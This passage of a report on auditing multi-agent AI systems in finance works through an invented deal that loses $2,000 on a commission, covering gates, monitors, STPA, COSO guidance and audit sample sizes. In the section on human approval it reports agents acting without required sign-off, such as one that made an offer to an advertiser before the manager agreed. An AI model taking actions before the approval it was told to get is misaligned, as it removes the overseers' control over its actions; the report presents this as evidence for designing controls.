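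The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, catalogs ordinary failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. Only misalignment between agents is about interaction by definition, and even there the cause may be one agent that ignored a clear message.

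In the systems used to develop MAST, agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures in those systems with failures in teams whose agents act for different parties and hold private information. Some failures occur only in the second kind of team. Others, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. The company in the invented deal falls between the two, with one orchestrator and four separate systems.

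*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched the MAST records for one type of error that can occur when agents use shared data at the same time. It found none in 600 records, so the rate in that collection is probably below 0.61%. This offers little reassurance to a company whose agents update the same orders and invoices, because the MAST records cover conversations and tool use, and the error concerns changes to shared data.

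People also disagree about what went wrong in a given failure. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examined failed puzzle attempts by teams of identical agents. In the largest group of similar failures, with 109 cases, agents working on a cube puzzle moved without confirming its layout. In another 78, agents gave incomplete information about the items in a puzzle. Four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, and their agreement was 0.398 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

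Agreement was higher in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where three annotators read records of failed tasks and named the agent mainly responsible and the step where the failure began. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. But the exercise assumes that one agent is mainly responsible. For the $2,000 loss, an annotator would have to blame one of four agents, even though all four did what their specifications required.

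The pricing case and the invented deal show that agents that each work well alone can produce a bad result together. None of these studies shows how often that happens in companies.

### Combining component results

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from computer science, is a good reply to the argument. It can combine results about individual parts into a result about the whole if the other parts guarantee each part's assumptions. Each part's specification must state what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

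Suppose the company adds a handoff from the SAP agent to the Workday agent. Let *p* be the price of the deal, *c* the total cost of outside services, *r* the cost figure that SAP sends to Workday, and *w* the commission. The specifications could then include:

- SAP agent's guarantee: the figure it sends is at least the total cost, so *r* ≥ *c*.
- Workday agent's assumption: *r* ≥ *c*.
- Workday agent's guarantee: the commission is no more than the price minus that figure, so *w* ≤ *p* − *r*.

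Together these give:

*w* ≤ *p* − *r* ≤ *p* − *c*

The commission therefore cannot exceed the margin. For the invented deal, SAP would send $82,000 and the Workday agent could set a commission of at most $18,000, so it would refuse to pay $20,000. If SAP sent a more cautious figure of $85,000, the limit would fall to $15,000 and the rule would still hold. Testers could check each agent separately, and the rule would follow by algebra.

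The SAP agent's guarantee also has to cover later orders. If it sends $82,000 and then buys another $5,000 of services for the same deal, the margin falls to $13,000, while the commission may already be $18,000. The company could require the SAP agent to reserve money for expected extras, or block further orders until someone reviews the commission.

The method also works when two parts depend on each other, as the booksellers' programs did. Datta and colleagues describe a version called rely-guarantee reasoning, in which each part must behave properly at each step, provided everything has gone properly up to then. Suppose the goal is to keep both prices at or below $100. If bordeebook's price is at most $100, profnath's program will set a price of at most $99.83. But if profnath's price is $100, bordeebook's program will set a price of $127.06. Checking each program separately against this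 condition would have exposed the problem. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $100, both prices would have stayed within the limit as long as they started there.

Component tests can help find a bad combination, but only if somebody writes specifications that together imply the chain rule. Spera objects that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed set of parts against a property chosen in advance, whereas agents can keep gaining new abilities. That is a good reason to repeat the check whenever an agent gets a new tool, but the method still works for the agents a company has now.

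### Where agents make the conditions hard to meet

A guarantee has to hold for every input that meets the assumption, but testers can try only some of them. This is a bigger problem for an AI model than for a program that multiplies two numbers. Reid and colleagues note that an agent can respond differently under identical conditions and a small change in wording can alter its performance dramatically. A sensible solution is to let the Workday agent propose a commission and have ordinary software enforce *w* ≤ *p* − *r*, so that the guarantee no longer depends on the model.

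Imperfect guarantees can also be combined. If SAP sends too low a figure for at most 1% of deals, and the Workday limit fails for at most 1%, the commission can exceed the margin on at most 2% of deals, even if the failures are related. But both rates have to hold for the company's real deals, and they may not if testers used simple contracts and the company sells complicated ones.

Agents often pass information in ordinary language, so they can easily interpret a phrase differently without anyone noticing. "Cost to date" could mean what the company has ordered, what suppliers have billed or what the company has paid. On the day of the sale, the SAP agent might correctly report that suppliers have billed nothing. If the Workday agent treats this as the full cost, it will allow a commission of up to $100,000. Both agents could pass their own tests because the testers gave the phrase different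 meanings.

The method also works only if there is no other way to perform the action. If a sales manager can change commissions by uploading a spreadsheet to Workday, the agent's guarantee doesn't cover those changes. Companies can miss such a route, particularly when a vendor adds it later.

Datta and colleagues describe a case of this in computer hardware. A security chip kept a list of the programs that a computer had loaded, so that an outside party could check them. The checking procedure was safe on the original hardware because only programs already on the list could add to it. A later version of the standard broke this assumption by introducing an instruction that let an unlisted program start with full access to the chip. Such a program could add entries for programs that the computer had never loaded, and the outside party would never detect it.

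A new model can change how an agent behaves. Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs retesting after a software update, and that an update can change how the whole system behaves. A company that relies on assume-guarantee reasoning should also check whether the update affects any guarantee that another agent depends on.

Rely-guarantee reasoning works for rules that forbid something, such as a commission above the margin, but not for an open-ended promise that something will eventually happen. "The company pays no commission before someone has reviewed the deal" is therefore a much better guarantee than "Someone will review the deal", because an auditor can identify exactly when a payment breaks it.

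### What SOC 1 reports leave to the customer

Companies usually can't test a vendor's internal controls themselves, so they often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG describes SOC 1 reports as the most common reports for business process controls and for IT general controls, which cover access to, changes to and operation of the systems that other controls depend on. A SOC 2 report covers areas such as security, availability and privacy, and may support some of the same IT general controls.

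A SOC 1 report is evidence about one component of a system. If the company in the invented deal had a clean report from each of its four vendors, it would have good evidence about the controls those reports cover, but no evidence about an orchestrator it built itself or about whether the right data passes between the vendors' systems.

The reports can also depend on controls that the provider expects the customer to operate, listed as complementary user entity controls. For example, a payroll provider's controls may be reliable only if the customer checks the data it sends. KPMG expects customers to depend more on such controls, carried out by people, as vendors build AI into their processes. An auditor should therefore find out who performs each control and look for evidence that they did.

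KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of a vendor's agents. It suggests checking whether the report has separate control objectives for agents or covers agents under the broader business system. If agents are covered under the broader system, the customer has to judge whether the controls are specific enough. For instance, a control that restricts who can change the payroll software might not cover a change to the agent's instructions. KPMG also cautions that customers may have limited ability to rely on a vendor's controls for the reliability of AI results, and may be unable to see how the vendor governs the model.

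The vendor may also depend on other companies, perhaps including the supplier of its AI model. KPMG advises customers to obtain reports on these subservice organizations where they are significant. It doesn't regard AI certifications as a substitute, because they generally don't address the specific points in a financial process where an error could occur.

For the invented deal, the four reports might contain something like this:

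| System | What the provider's controls cover | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Only authorized accounts can close a deal | Remove accounts that no longer need access |
| Oracle | The ledger records each entry as received | Check that revenue is ready to record |
| SAP | The system blocks orders above the set limit | Set and review the limit |
| Workday | The system applies the approved commission rate | Approve the plan and check the data sent to Workday |

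The customer could do everything in the last column and still pay the $20,000 commission, because the data sent to Workday is correct and no row compares the commission with the cost in SAP.

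## Controls and tests that cover the whole transaction

The company in the invented deal can make the missing comparison a separate control, which requires that commission not exceed margin. The $100,000 deal breaks this chain rule by $2,000. The company can apply the rule in a simulation before the agents go live, before it pays a commission, and after a deal is complete.

### One rule, three uses

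A gate is software that holds a payment unless the transaction meets a condition. Here, the gate would read the price from Salesforce and the commission from Workday, use the deal number to add up the orders in SAP, and compare the commission with the margin. It would hold the payment because the $20,000 commission exceeds the $18,000 margin.

The gate also needs a rule for missing data. If a deal needs outside services but SAP shows no order for it, the gate should hold the payment instead of treating the cost as zero.

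Holding a payment doesn't settle what the company owes. The approved plan promises 20%, so the salesperson may be entitled to the $20,000 whatever the margin. Someone with authority over the plan has to decide, and the gate ensures that this person learns of the loss before the company pays.

A monitor applies the same rule to completed deals, perhaps every week. It can't stop a payment, but it can use costs that arrived too late for the gate. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, notes that effective control often combines prevention and detection. The PwC case involved 87 losses in nine months, or a little over two a week. If they came at a fairly even pace, a weekly monitor with complete cost data would probably have reported the pattern within the first month.

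A month without alerts may mean that the gate works, or only that no bad deal reached it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must test a control directly and can't infer that it works from an absence of errors. An auditor could submit a made-up deal with an excessive commission to a test copy of the gate and see whether the gate catches it.

In a simulation, testers run made-up deals through copies of the agents, the orchestrator and the four systems. They choose the true costs, so they know the right answer from the start. A run fails if the commission exceeds the margin at the end of the run. Agents that never paid anyone would pass this test, so the testers also need to check that commissions on profitable deals go out in full and on time.

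Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) checked the pass criteria for *CoworkerBench*, a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, in a way worth copying. Before using a task, they made sure that a correct workday passed every check and that deliberately wrong ones, about seven per task, failed. They also discarded any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written. In the invented company, a deal with $60,000 of outside costs should pay out and one with $82,000 should not. If the simulated supplier never sends its bill, the run should count as neither a pass nor a failure.

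| Use | When it runs | Data it needs | Result for the invented deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Before payment | Price, commission and all orders so far | Holds the $20,000 |
| Monitor | After completion, and again when a cost changes | Price, commission paid and final supplier bills | Reports a $2,000 loss |
| Simulation | Before launch and after changes | Test deals with known costs, and copies of the agents, orchestrator and systems | Fails the run |

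### When the third-party cost becomes known

The gate and the monitor can reach different answers about the same deal because the cost changes over time. Suppose that the salesperson had stayed on the 12% rate, for a commission of $12,000, and that the supplier later billed for extra work:

| Date | Event | Cost on file | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 10:03 | Oracle posts the revenue | None | Unknown |
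| March 2, 10:41 | SAP places the order | $82,000 | $18,000 |
| March 31 | Payroll pays the commission | $82,000 | $18,000 |
| April 20 | Supplier bills for extra work | $89,000 | $11,000 |

On March 31 the gate correctly lets the $12,000 through. On April 20 the monitor correctly reports that the company has lost $1,000.

The company could make the gate stricter. If past projects typically cost 10% more than the original order, the company could set the gate to use a cost of $90,200 and a margin of $9,800. The gate would then hold the $12,000 commission, but it would also hold commissions on many deals that turn out fine. As a compromise, the company could pay $9,800 on March 31 and decide about the other $2,200 after the final bill.

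An auditor should also find out whether the gate's cost figure is an estimate, an order, a bill or a payment.

### Finding the rules before a loss

The commission rule looks obvious once somebody has lost money. To find such rules earlier, an auditor can ask which losses must not occur and then which handoffs could produce them. Engineers who work on aircraft and self-driving cars use a method of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in the way parts interact. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to AI agents:

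1. List everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Work out which behavior of the system could cause the loss.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague what the appointment is for. The user values privacy, so one rule bars the agent from sending anyone another person's private details. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee after a change, because the colleague values timely news.

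In the invented company, the owners want profit, so the loss to prevent is a deal that pays out more than it brings in. Salespeople want to be paid promptly, so a commission that never arrives also counts as a loss. Counting the salespeople's losses as well stops the company from adopting a gate that protects the owners by holding everything.

The next step is to go through the handoffs. STPA considers four ways an instruction can cause harm: it may be missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. For the handoff that carries the cost from SAP to the gate, the analysis might produce these rules:

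| Fault in the handoff | How it causes the loss | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No cost arrives | The gate treats the cost as zero | Pay nothing without a cost record |
| The figure is wrong | SAP sends the amount billed, not the amount ordered | The figure must match the total of the deal's orders |
| The timing is wrong | The gate uses a copy from the day of the sale | Read the cost at the moment of payment |
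| Updates stop too soon | Later orders never reach the gate | Repeat the comparison after every new order |

The gate and the orchestrator belong in the analysis too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis, and included the validation software and the engineer on call. It found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report sent out with unresolved errors. An auditor of the invented company could likewise check who can switch off the gate and whether anyone would notice.

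Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four kinds: those that block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or require a person to confirm one. Software outside the agent enforces all four kinds. The company could block payments for deals with no cost record, require a new comparison after each order, allow commissions on deals with no outside services without asking, and require a person to confirm any commission above the margin.

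The evidence for this approach is still early. The researchers built a logical model of the calendar agent, which has three tools, and used software to search its possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with the rules in force. The researchers had not yet built software to intercept a working agent's actions.

The analysis also covers only the losses that people think of, which is a good reason to include staff from sales, purchasing and payroll. Internal auditors can ask management for its list of losses and point out gaps. Management has to choose and own the rules, because otherwise the auditors would later be giving assurance on their own work.

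### The orchestrator as a system in audit scope

The orchestrator controls whether the pay agent receives the cost, but a company can easily leave it off the list of systems that matter for its accounts because it doesn't post revenue or make payments itself. Acciarri and Sullivan ask whether companies include the orchestrator in their IT general controls and in the yearly assessment of financial-reporting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law for listed companies.

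BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the four usual categories of general controls (user access, program change, computer operations and program development) may need to extend to orchestration software, agents, models and the software that feeds them data. It says AI doesn't necessarily need new categories. The firm advises auditors to assess each component separately, because the company may run some and vendors may run the rest.

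**Access.** The auditor needs a list of everyone, including the vendor's administrators, who can edit the routing, the instructions or the stored credentials. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the orchestrator decide when to request an action while separate software authorizes and performs it. That software checks the authorization again at execution, since circumstances may have changed. The second check is useful for commissions, because an agent may set one on March 2 that payroll might not pay until March 31. The researchers tried the design on an agent that analyzes investment portfolios, and the boundaries they tested held. They caution that the separation provides security only if the parts also have separate credentials and privileges.

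**Change approval.** Suppose someone who wants commissions to appear sooner tells the orchestrator to contact the Workday agent without waiting for the SAP order. This might be a one-line edit, and none of the four platforms would record it as a change. The owners of sales, purchasing and payroll should all have to approve it, because each may know of a consequence the others don't.

Before the edit goes live, the company can simulate its effect by replaying last quarter's deals under the old and new routing and counting the deals in each where the commission exceeds the margin. If the count rises from 2 to 31, the edit needs more work even though every agent still follows its specification. Old deals won't reveal problems with a new product or contract, so testers should add some made-up deals.

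The orchestrator should log which version of the routing was in force, what it sent to each agent and who made any changes. Where the impact is significant, COSO calls for records detailed enough to support an investigation. Each business system should also keep its own records, so that the auditor can check the orchestrator's log against them.

### COSO's orchestration profile and PwC's five practices

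COSO's guidance on generative AI, published in February 2026, includes a short control profile for orchestration. It lists four main risks: routing that creates conflicts between duties, incorrect logic that misapplies policy, unapproved changes to routing, and unclear reasons for the order in which work gets done. It suggests controls under each of the five components of COSO's framework:

| Component | Suggested controls |
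|---|---|
| Control environment | Assign a steward to each AI-driven workflow and define who must approve changes |
| Risk assessment | Test routing on unusual cases and look for conflicting duties |
| Control activities | Simulate routing changes, require several parties to approve them, and show users the reason for a route |
| Information and communication | Notify people when routing changes and give them a way to dispute it |
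| Monitoring | Audit the results of routing and study overrides and escalations |

In COSO's example, an internal audit department's AI system sent audit papers to a junior employee because someone had tagged that person's expertise incorrectly. In response, the steward added a second check for high-risk papers.

The profile also suggests measuring the share of automatically approved transactions that stay within the rules, the rates of overrides and escalations, and the number of conflicts between duties. The invented deal could score well on all of these, because every approval was within its system's rules, nobody overrode anything, and a count of conflicts inside each platform would be zero. A company that adopts these metrics should also count the transactions that break a chain rule.

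PwC's five practices cover similar ground:

1. Keep a complete inventory of agents, including those that business users build.
2. Make transactions traceable from start to finish.
3. Evaluate segregation of duties across the whole transaction chain.
4. Replace periodic testing with continuous monitoring, broader samples and set limits for acceptable variation.
5. Treat the orchestrator as a critical system, with controls over access and changes, monitoring and a wider audit scope.

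The usefulness of the fourth practice depends on what the company monitors. In the PwC case, four monitors that each watched one platform around the clock would have reported nothing, because every step was permitted. The useful monitor compares commission with margin, a check that isn't on PwC's list.

Neither COSO nor PwC publishes data on how well its recommendations work. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations through a formal process, from guidance such as the generative AI paper, which helps companies apply the frameworks. An auditor can reasonably use the profile as a checklist, but a company that skips an item hasn't necessarily failed to meet the framework.

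### Where a person should approve

An approval is a reliable control only if the action can't happen without it. Jing found that telling models to seek approval did not reliably stop them from taking unapproved actions. The software that releases a payment should therefore require approval, regardless of the agent's instructions.

The workplace simulations of Barres and colleagues also suggest that agents are weaker at restraint than at getting work done. On average, eleven models passed 92.8% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons, but 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. Giving models more time to reason reduced failures to act by 30% and failures to hold back by only 10%.

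In one task, an agent at a television station needed the sales manager's written agreement before offering a replacement to an advertiser whose show had lost its slot. In two of three runs, it made the offer before getting that agreement. In one of those runs, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

Approval should come before other people start to rely on an action. In the hypothetical deal, Workday might show the salesperson a $20,000 commission on March 2. Stopping the payment on March 31 would save the company money, but the salesperson may have spent four weeks counting on the money. If Workday sends commission statements immediately, the company should check the rule before the statement goes out and again before payment.

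COSO recommends human review in proportion to the risk, considering how quickly harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. A draft quote that an employee can still correct needs less review than a payment to a new supplier.

Checking every transaction by hand can be a full-time job. If a company pays 1,000 commissions a month and each takes ten minutes to check against the contract and purchase orders, the work takes about 167 hours. If the gate clears the simple cases and sends 60 to a person, it takes ten hours. The reviewer also pays closer attention because problems turn up more often. If 20 of the 1,000 commissions are wrong and all 20 are among those 60, the reviewer finds a problem in one case out of three instead of one in 50.

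To avoid consent fatigue, Doshi and colleagues would ask for confirmation only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. The reviewer still needs a deadline and a stand-in, because delaying a commission while the reviewer is on vacation harms an employee who did nothing wrong. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the software should send the request to the stand-in and keep holding the payment.

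### How many combinations to test

The simulation needs a set of test deals. Suppose each of the four agents can face ten conditions, such as ten types of contract for the Salesforce agent or ten commission arrangements for the Workday agent. Testing each agent alone under each condition takes 40 tests, but testing every combination across the whole chain takes 10,000 (10 × 10 × 10 × 10).

Few companies will run 10,000 simulations after every change, so testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. Any two agents with 10 conditions each have 100 pairs between them, and each test can include only one of these, so testers need at least 100 tests. With four agents, 100 carefully chosen tests can still cover every pair, although test-design software may produce a somewhat larger set.

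Testing pairs of conditions may still miss a loss that occurs only when three conditions hold at once. Three agents have 1,000 combinations between them, so covering every three-way combination would take at least 1,000 tests. A set of 100 tests covers at most 10% of them.

Testers can make this easier by how they choose the conditions. If they express the outside cost as a share of the price, the invented loss depends on two numbers, the cost share and the commission rate, instead of three (price, outside cost and commission rate). The deal breaks the rule when the cost share and the commission rate add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 102% (82% + 20%). Testing all pairs would then include this case, provided that both values are on the testers' lists.

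Some tests should use values at or just past the limit. On a $100,000 deal with a 20% commission, the rule holds at an outside cost of $80,000, which leaves a margin equal to the commission, and fails at $80,001. Testers should also vary the order of events. After the Salesforce agent closes a deal, the other three agents can act in six orders, and the company may lose money only when the Workday agent acts before the SAP agent.

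### How many runs are enough

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records and question staff along the way. AS 2201 describes this as a useful way to spot a missing control. An auditor who walked through the invented deal and asked who compares commission with cost might have found the gap quickly. But one walkthrough shows only what the agents did in that transaction, and Acciarri and Sullivan ask whether audit departments still rely on such one-time checks for AI-powered processes.

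To estimate how often the chain fails, the auditor needs repeated runs. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 58 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
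| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 25 runs without a failure, the chain could still fail on about one deal in nine. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of runs gives a close estimate of this possible failure rate.

Official audit sample sizes are based on similar arithmetic. The *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) uses a sample of 45 items with no deviations to conclude, with 90% confidence, that a control fails at most 5% of the time. For compliance tests where the related controls are not effective, it raises the confidence level to 95% and the minimum sample to 58. These figures assume a population of more than 5,000 items. A 5% limit would allow up to 50 bad commissions in 1,000 deals, so a company with that many deals may want a stricter limit.

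Two other GAO rules are useful for testing agents. If the auditor can't test a selected item and no alternative procedure works, the item generally counts as a deviation, so a deal whose outside cost nobody can trace would count against the control. And an auditor who finds too many deviations in a sample of 45 shouldn't simply add items and read the result from the same table, because that would give a failing control extra chances to pass.

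The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same deal are not. Barres and colleagues ran each of their 100 tasks three times. The best agent, using OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. If it had a 68.2% chance of passing each task on any run, and the runs were independent, it would have passed 96.8% at least once and only 31.7% all three times. Some tasks must therefore have been consistently easier for the agent than others.

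*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) deals with this by separating the variation between runs of the same task from the variation between tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured both for one model on 87 tasks and found that 78% of the variation in scores lay between tasks. An auditor can roughly estimate the effect with the formula that reduced nine models to about 2.2 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.78, 12 runs of the same deal count as about 1.25 independent runs. An auditor who runs 25 deals 12 times each therefore has 300 results but the equivalent of only about 31 independent ones, so the upper bound is about 9% instead of 1%. The auditor would learn much more about the company's deals as a whole by running 300 different deals once each.

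Repeating tests is the only way to find transactions that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of them at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, solving 47.53% every time. A company that tested each task only until it succeeded would have chosen Kimi-K3 over the more consistent model. A sensible plan is to run many different transactions once and repeat the ones that came closest to breaking a rule.

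### Fixed rules, variable agents and model updates

Auditors have good reason to test some automated controls only once. The Australian auditing standard *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (AUASB, 2021) lists consistent application of predefined rules among the benefits of IT. If a program correctly blocks one order above $100,000, it should block the next one too.

AS 2201 allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests a fully automated control once and uses the result as a baseline in later years. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the specific tests as long as the control hasn't changed and the general controls over access, program changes and operations still work. After a while, the auditor has to establish a new baseline.

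The commission gate is a good candidate for this treatment. Its formula can be tested with five cases: a commission below, equal to and above the margin, a missing cost and a negative cost. The negative cost matters because, as AS 2201 notes, a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when credits appear. A supplier's refund attached to the wrong deal would make that deal look more profitable than it is, so the auditor has to check the data the control uses as well as its formula.

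The argument for benchmarking doesn't apply to an agent. The Workday agent may handle a contract correctly on Monday and misread it on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed anything. *ISA 330*, the international standard on how auditors respond to risk, requires evidence of how consistently a company applied a control and by what means. One test and proof that the program is unchanged may provide much of this evidence for a fixed rule, but the auditor needs to test many runs of an agent. This is another reason to let ordinary software enforce the commission limit.

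A model update restarts the count of runs, because the earlier runs tested a different model. If the company has 300 clean runs on different deals and does 25 more clean runs after the vendor replaces the model, the upper bound for the new model is 11.3%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of faults and found that a stronger model made them much more consistent. The share of cases solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. The old results could not have predicted the size of this improvement, and another update might make an agent worse at one company's contracts.

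The company should also restart the count after it changes an agent's instructions, tools or routing. The gate can keep its baseline if its own program and data sources stay the same.

COSO suggests that a company require its vendors to give notice of changes, and that it test updates before they go live. In one of COSO's examples, a vendor's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the legal team returned to the old version within 24 hours. The company in the invented deal could rerun its simulations before accepting a new model, then have a person check the first 300 commissions against the purchase orders. If all 300 were correct and the deals were a fair sample of its business, the upper bound on the failure rate would return to about 1%.

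## Whether a missing control is a deficiency when every existing control worked

Under the US audit standard, a missing control can be a deficiency even if every existing control worked. Acciarri and Sullivan say the controls in the PwC case "didn't fail." That fairly describes the controls the company had, since by their account every access review passed and every action was authorized, but an auditor also has to ask whether the company needed others.

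### Deficiencies of design and operation

In AS 2201, the PCAOB separates two kinds of deficiency:

- Design: the company lacks a control that it needs to meet a control objective, or has one that would not meet the objective even if it worked as intended.
- Operation: a well-designed control does not work as intended, or the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

A control objective is a specific target for judging controls, such as recording revenue in the right period. For audits outside the PCAOB's remit, O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* gives the same definition of a design deficiency.

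An auditor tests the design of controls by asking whether they would meet the objective if competent people with the right authority operated them as prescribed, so the test assumes that the existing controls work. In the invented deal, each agent follows its specification, so none is defective. But the company still has a control deficiency, because no control would stop a $20,000 commission on an $18,000 margin. Acciarri and Sullivan's other remark, that the controls "weren't built for this," comes close to describing a design deficiency.

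Small changes to the invented company would change the kind of deficiency:

| Control over the commission | What happens | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to review it | The company pays $20,000 | Design: a control is missing |
| A manager must check the rate against the plan | The manager checks the rate and approves $20,000 | Design: the check leaves out the cost |
| A manager must compare the commission with the margin | The manager approves it without looking up the cost | Operation: the manager skips the check |
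| A manager must compare the commission with the margin | The manager sees the loss but can't stop the payment | Operation: the manager lacks authority |

The difference affects the fix. Reminding the manager to follow the procedure helps only if the manager skipped part of it. If the procedure leaves out the cost, the company has to rewrite it.

The table uses the PCAOB's terms for a purpose they don't strictly cover. AS 2201 concerns the risk of a misstatement in the accounts, and a company can lose money on a deal without misstating its accounts.

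### An operating loss with correct accounts

COSO's framework covers operations and compliance as well as reporting, but the rules for listed companies are narrower. When the SEC (2003), the US securities regulator, wrote the rules for management's yearly assessment of controls, it considered requests for a broader definition but kept the focus on financial reporting, mainly because it read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that way. It also noted that many commenters on the proposal expected even the narrower rules to be a substantial burden on companies.

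North Carolina's state treasurer gives the example of a company that uses security devices to protect its inventory and also counts the inventory regularly. If the devices fail, thieves may take some of the goods, but a timely and accurate count still prevents a material misstatement in the accounts.

The same reasoning applies to the commission. If the company records $100,000 of revenue, $82,000 of outside services and a $20,000 commission in the right period, its accounts correctly show a $2,000 loss. The missing comparison is a deficiency in operations but, on these facts, not necessarily in financial reporting.

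Whether the missing comparison is an accounting matter also depends on authorization. The PCAOB's definition of control over financial reporting includes reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorized. The SEC cites a similar legal duty, dating from 1977, to keep accounting controls that ensure transactions follow management's general or specific authorization. The approved commission plan is a general authorization that allows the 20% rate, so the payment was authorized even if management didn't foresee the loss. If the plan had capped commissions at the margin, $2,000 of the payment would have been unauthorized, and the missing comparison would have been an accounting matter too.

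### Revenue or costs in the wrong period

Acciarri and Sullivan report that the Oracle agent posted revenue before the related costs were fully visible. That could be harmless if the costs reached the ledger before the company closed its books for the period. They don't say whether any revenue or cost was recorded in the wrong period.

In the invented company, suppose the customer receives all of the work in April, so both the revenue and the cost of outside services belong in the second quarter. The Oracle agent posts the $100,000 on March 2, and the $82,000 cost reaches the ledger in April. Before commission, the deal's margin looks like this:

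| | January–March | April–June | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| As posted | $100,000 | −$82,000 | $18,000 |

The annual figures are right, but the figures for both quarters are wrong. The quarterly errors matter because the PCAOB's definition of a material weakness, the most severe kind of deficiency, covers interim accounts as well as annual ones. The company needs a control to confirm that it has delivered the work before it posts the revenue. Comparing commission with margin would not fix the timing, so an auditor who found both problems should report two missing controls.

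COSO describes a similar case in which an accounting team used AI to estimate expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and failed to record the monthly expense. The team caught the omission in its month-end review of unexpected differences, but the mistake still delayed the closing of the books and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a controller's review of the automatic entries.

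### How auditors judge severity

Under AS 2201, the severity of a financial-reporting deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. A company that happened to deliver every project in the quarter it was sold could have correct accounts and still have a material weakness.

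The auditor can assess the likelihood without assigning it a percentage. Relevant factors include how much judgment the amount requires, how exposed the asset is to loss or fraud, and how the deficiency interacts with other controls and deficiencies. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account may together be a material weakness.

To judge how large a misstatement could be, the auditor looks at the amounts exposed. Suppose the company closes 100 deals a quarter, each worth $100,000 and requiring outside services. The exposed revenue is $10 million, which is generally the most the company could overstate. If ten of those deals close in one quarter but are not delivered until the next, the likely overstatement is $1 million. That could easily be material to a company with $20 million of quarterly revenue, but probably not to one with $5 billion.

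Another control may reduce the severity of the deficiency if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A finance manager who compares delivery records with revenue on every deal above $50,000 before the quarter closes would probably find the ten early entries, but one who investigates only when total revenue differs from the forecast by more than $5 million would probably miss them.

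PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the predecessor of AS 2201, gives the example of a company with large unreconciled differences in the accounts between its own units. The standard classifies this as a material weakness because the transactions are often large, misstatements have happened frequently and no other control makes up for the problem. Past errors therefore help to show that more are likely, but an auditor can find a material weakness without them.

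AS 2201 has three levels of severity:

| Level | Meaning | What the external auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The controls may not prevent or detect a misstatement in time | Tells management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Also tells the audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement | Tells both in writing and gives an adverse opinion on the controls |

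An adverse opinion means that the auditor considers the company's controls over financial reporting ineffective. One material weakness is enough.

External auditors don't have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness, so they could complete a proper audit of financial reporting without looking for commissions that exceed margins. Internal auditors have a wider remit.

### What an internal audit finding contains

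The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) cover controls over the efficient use of resources and the protection of assets, so an operating loss can lead to a finding even if the accounts are correct. A finding is a gap between the criteria, which describe how an activity should work, and the condition, which is how it works now. The implementation advice suggests documenting five elements, which for the invented deal might read:

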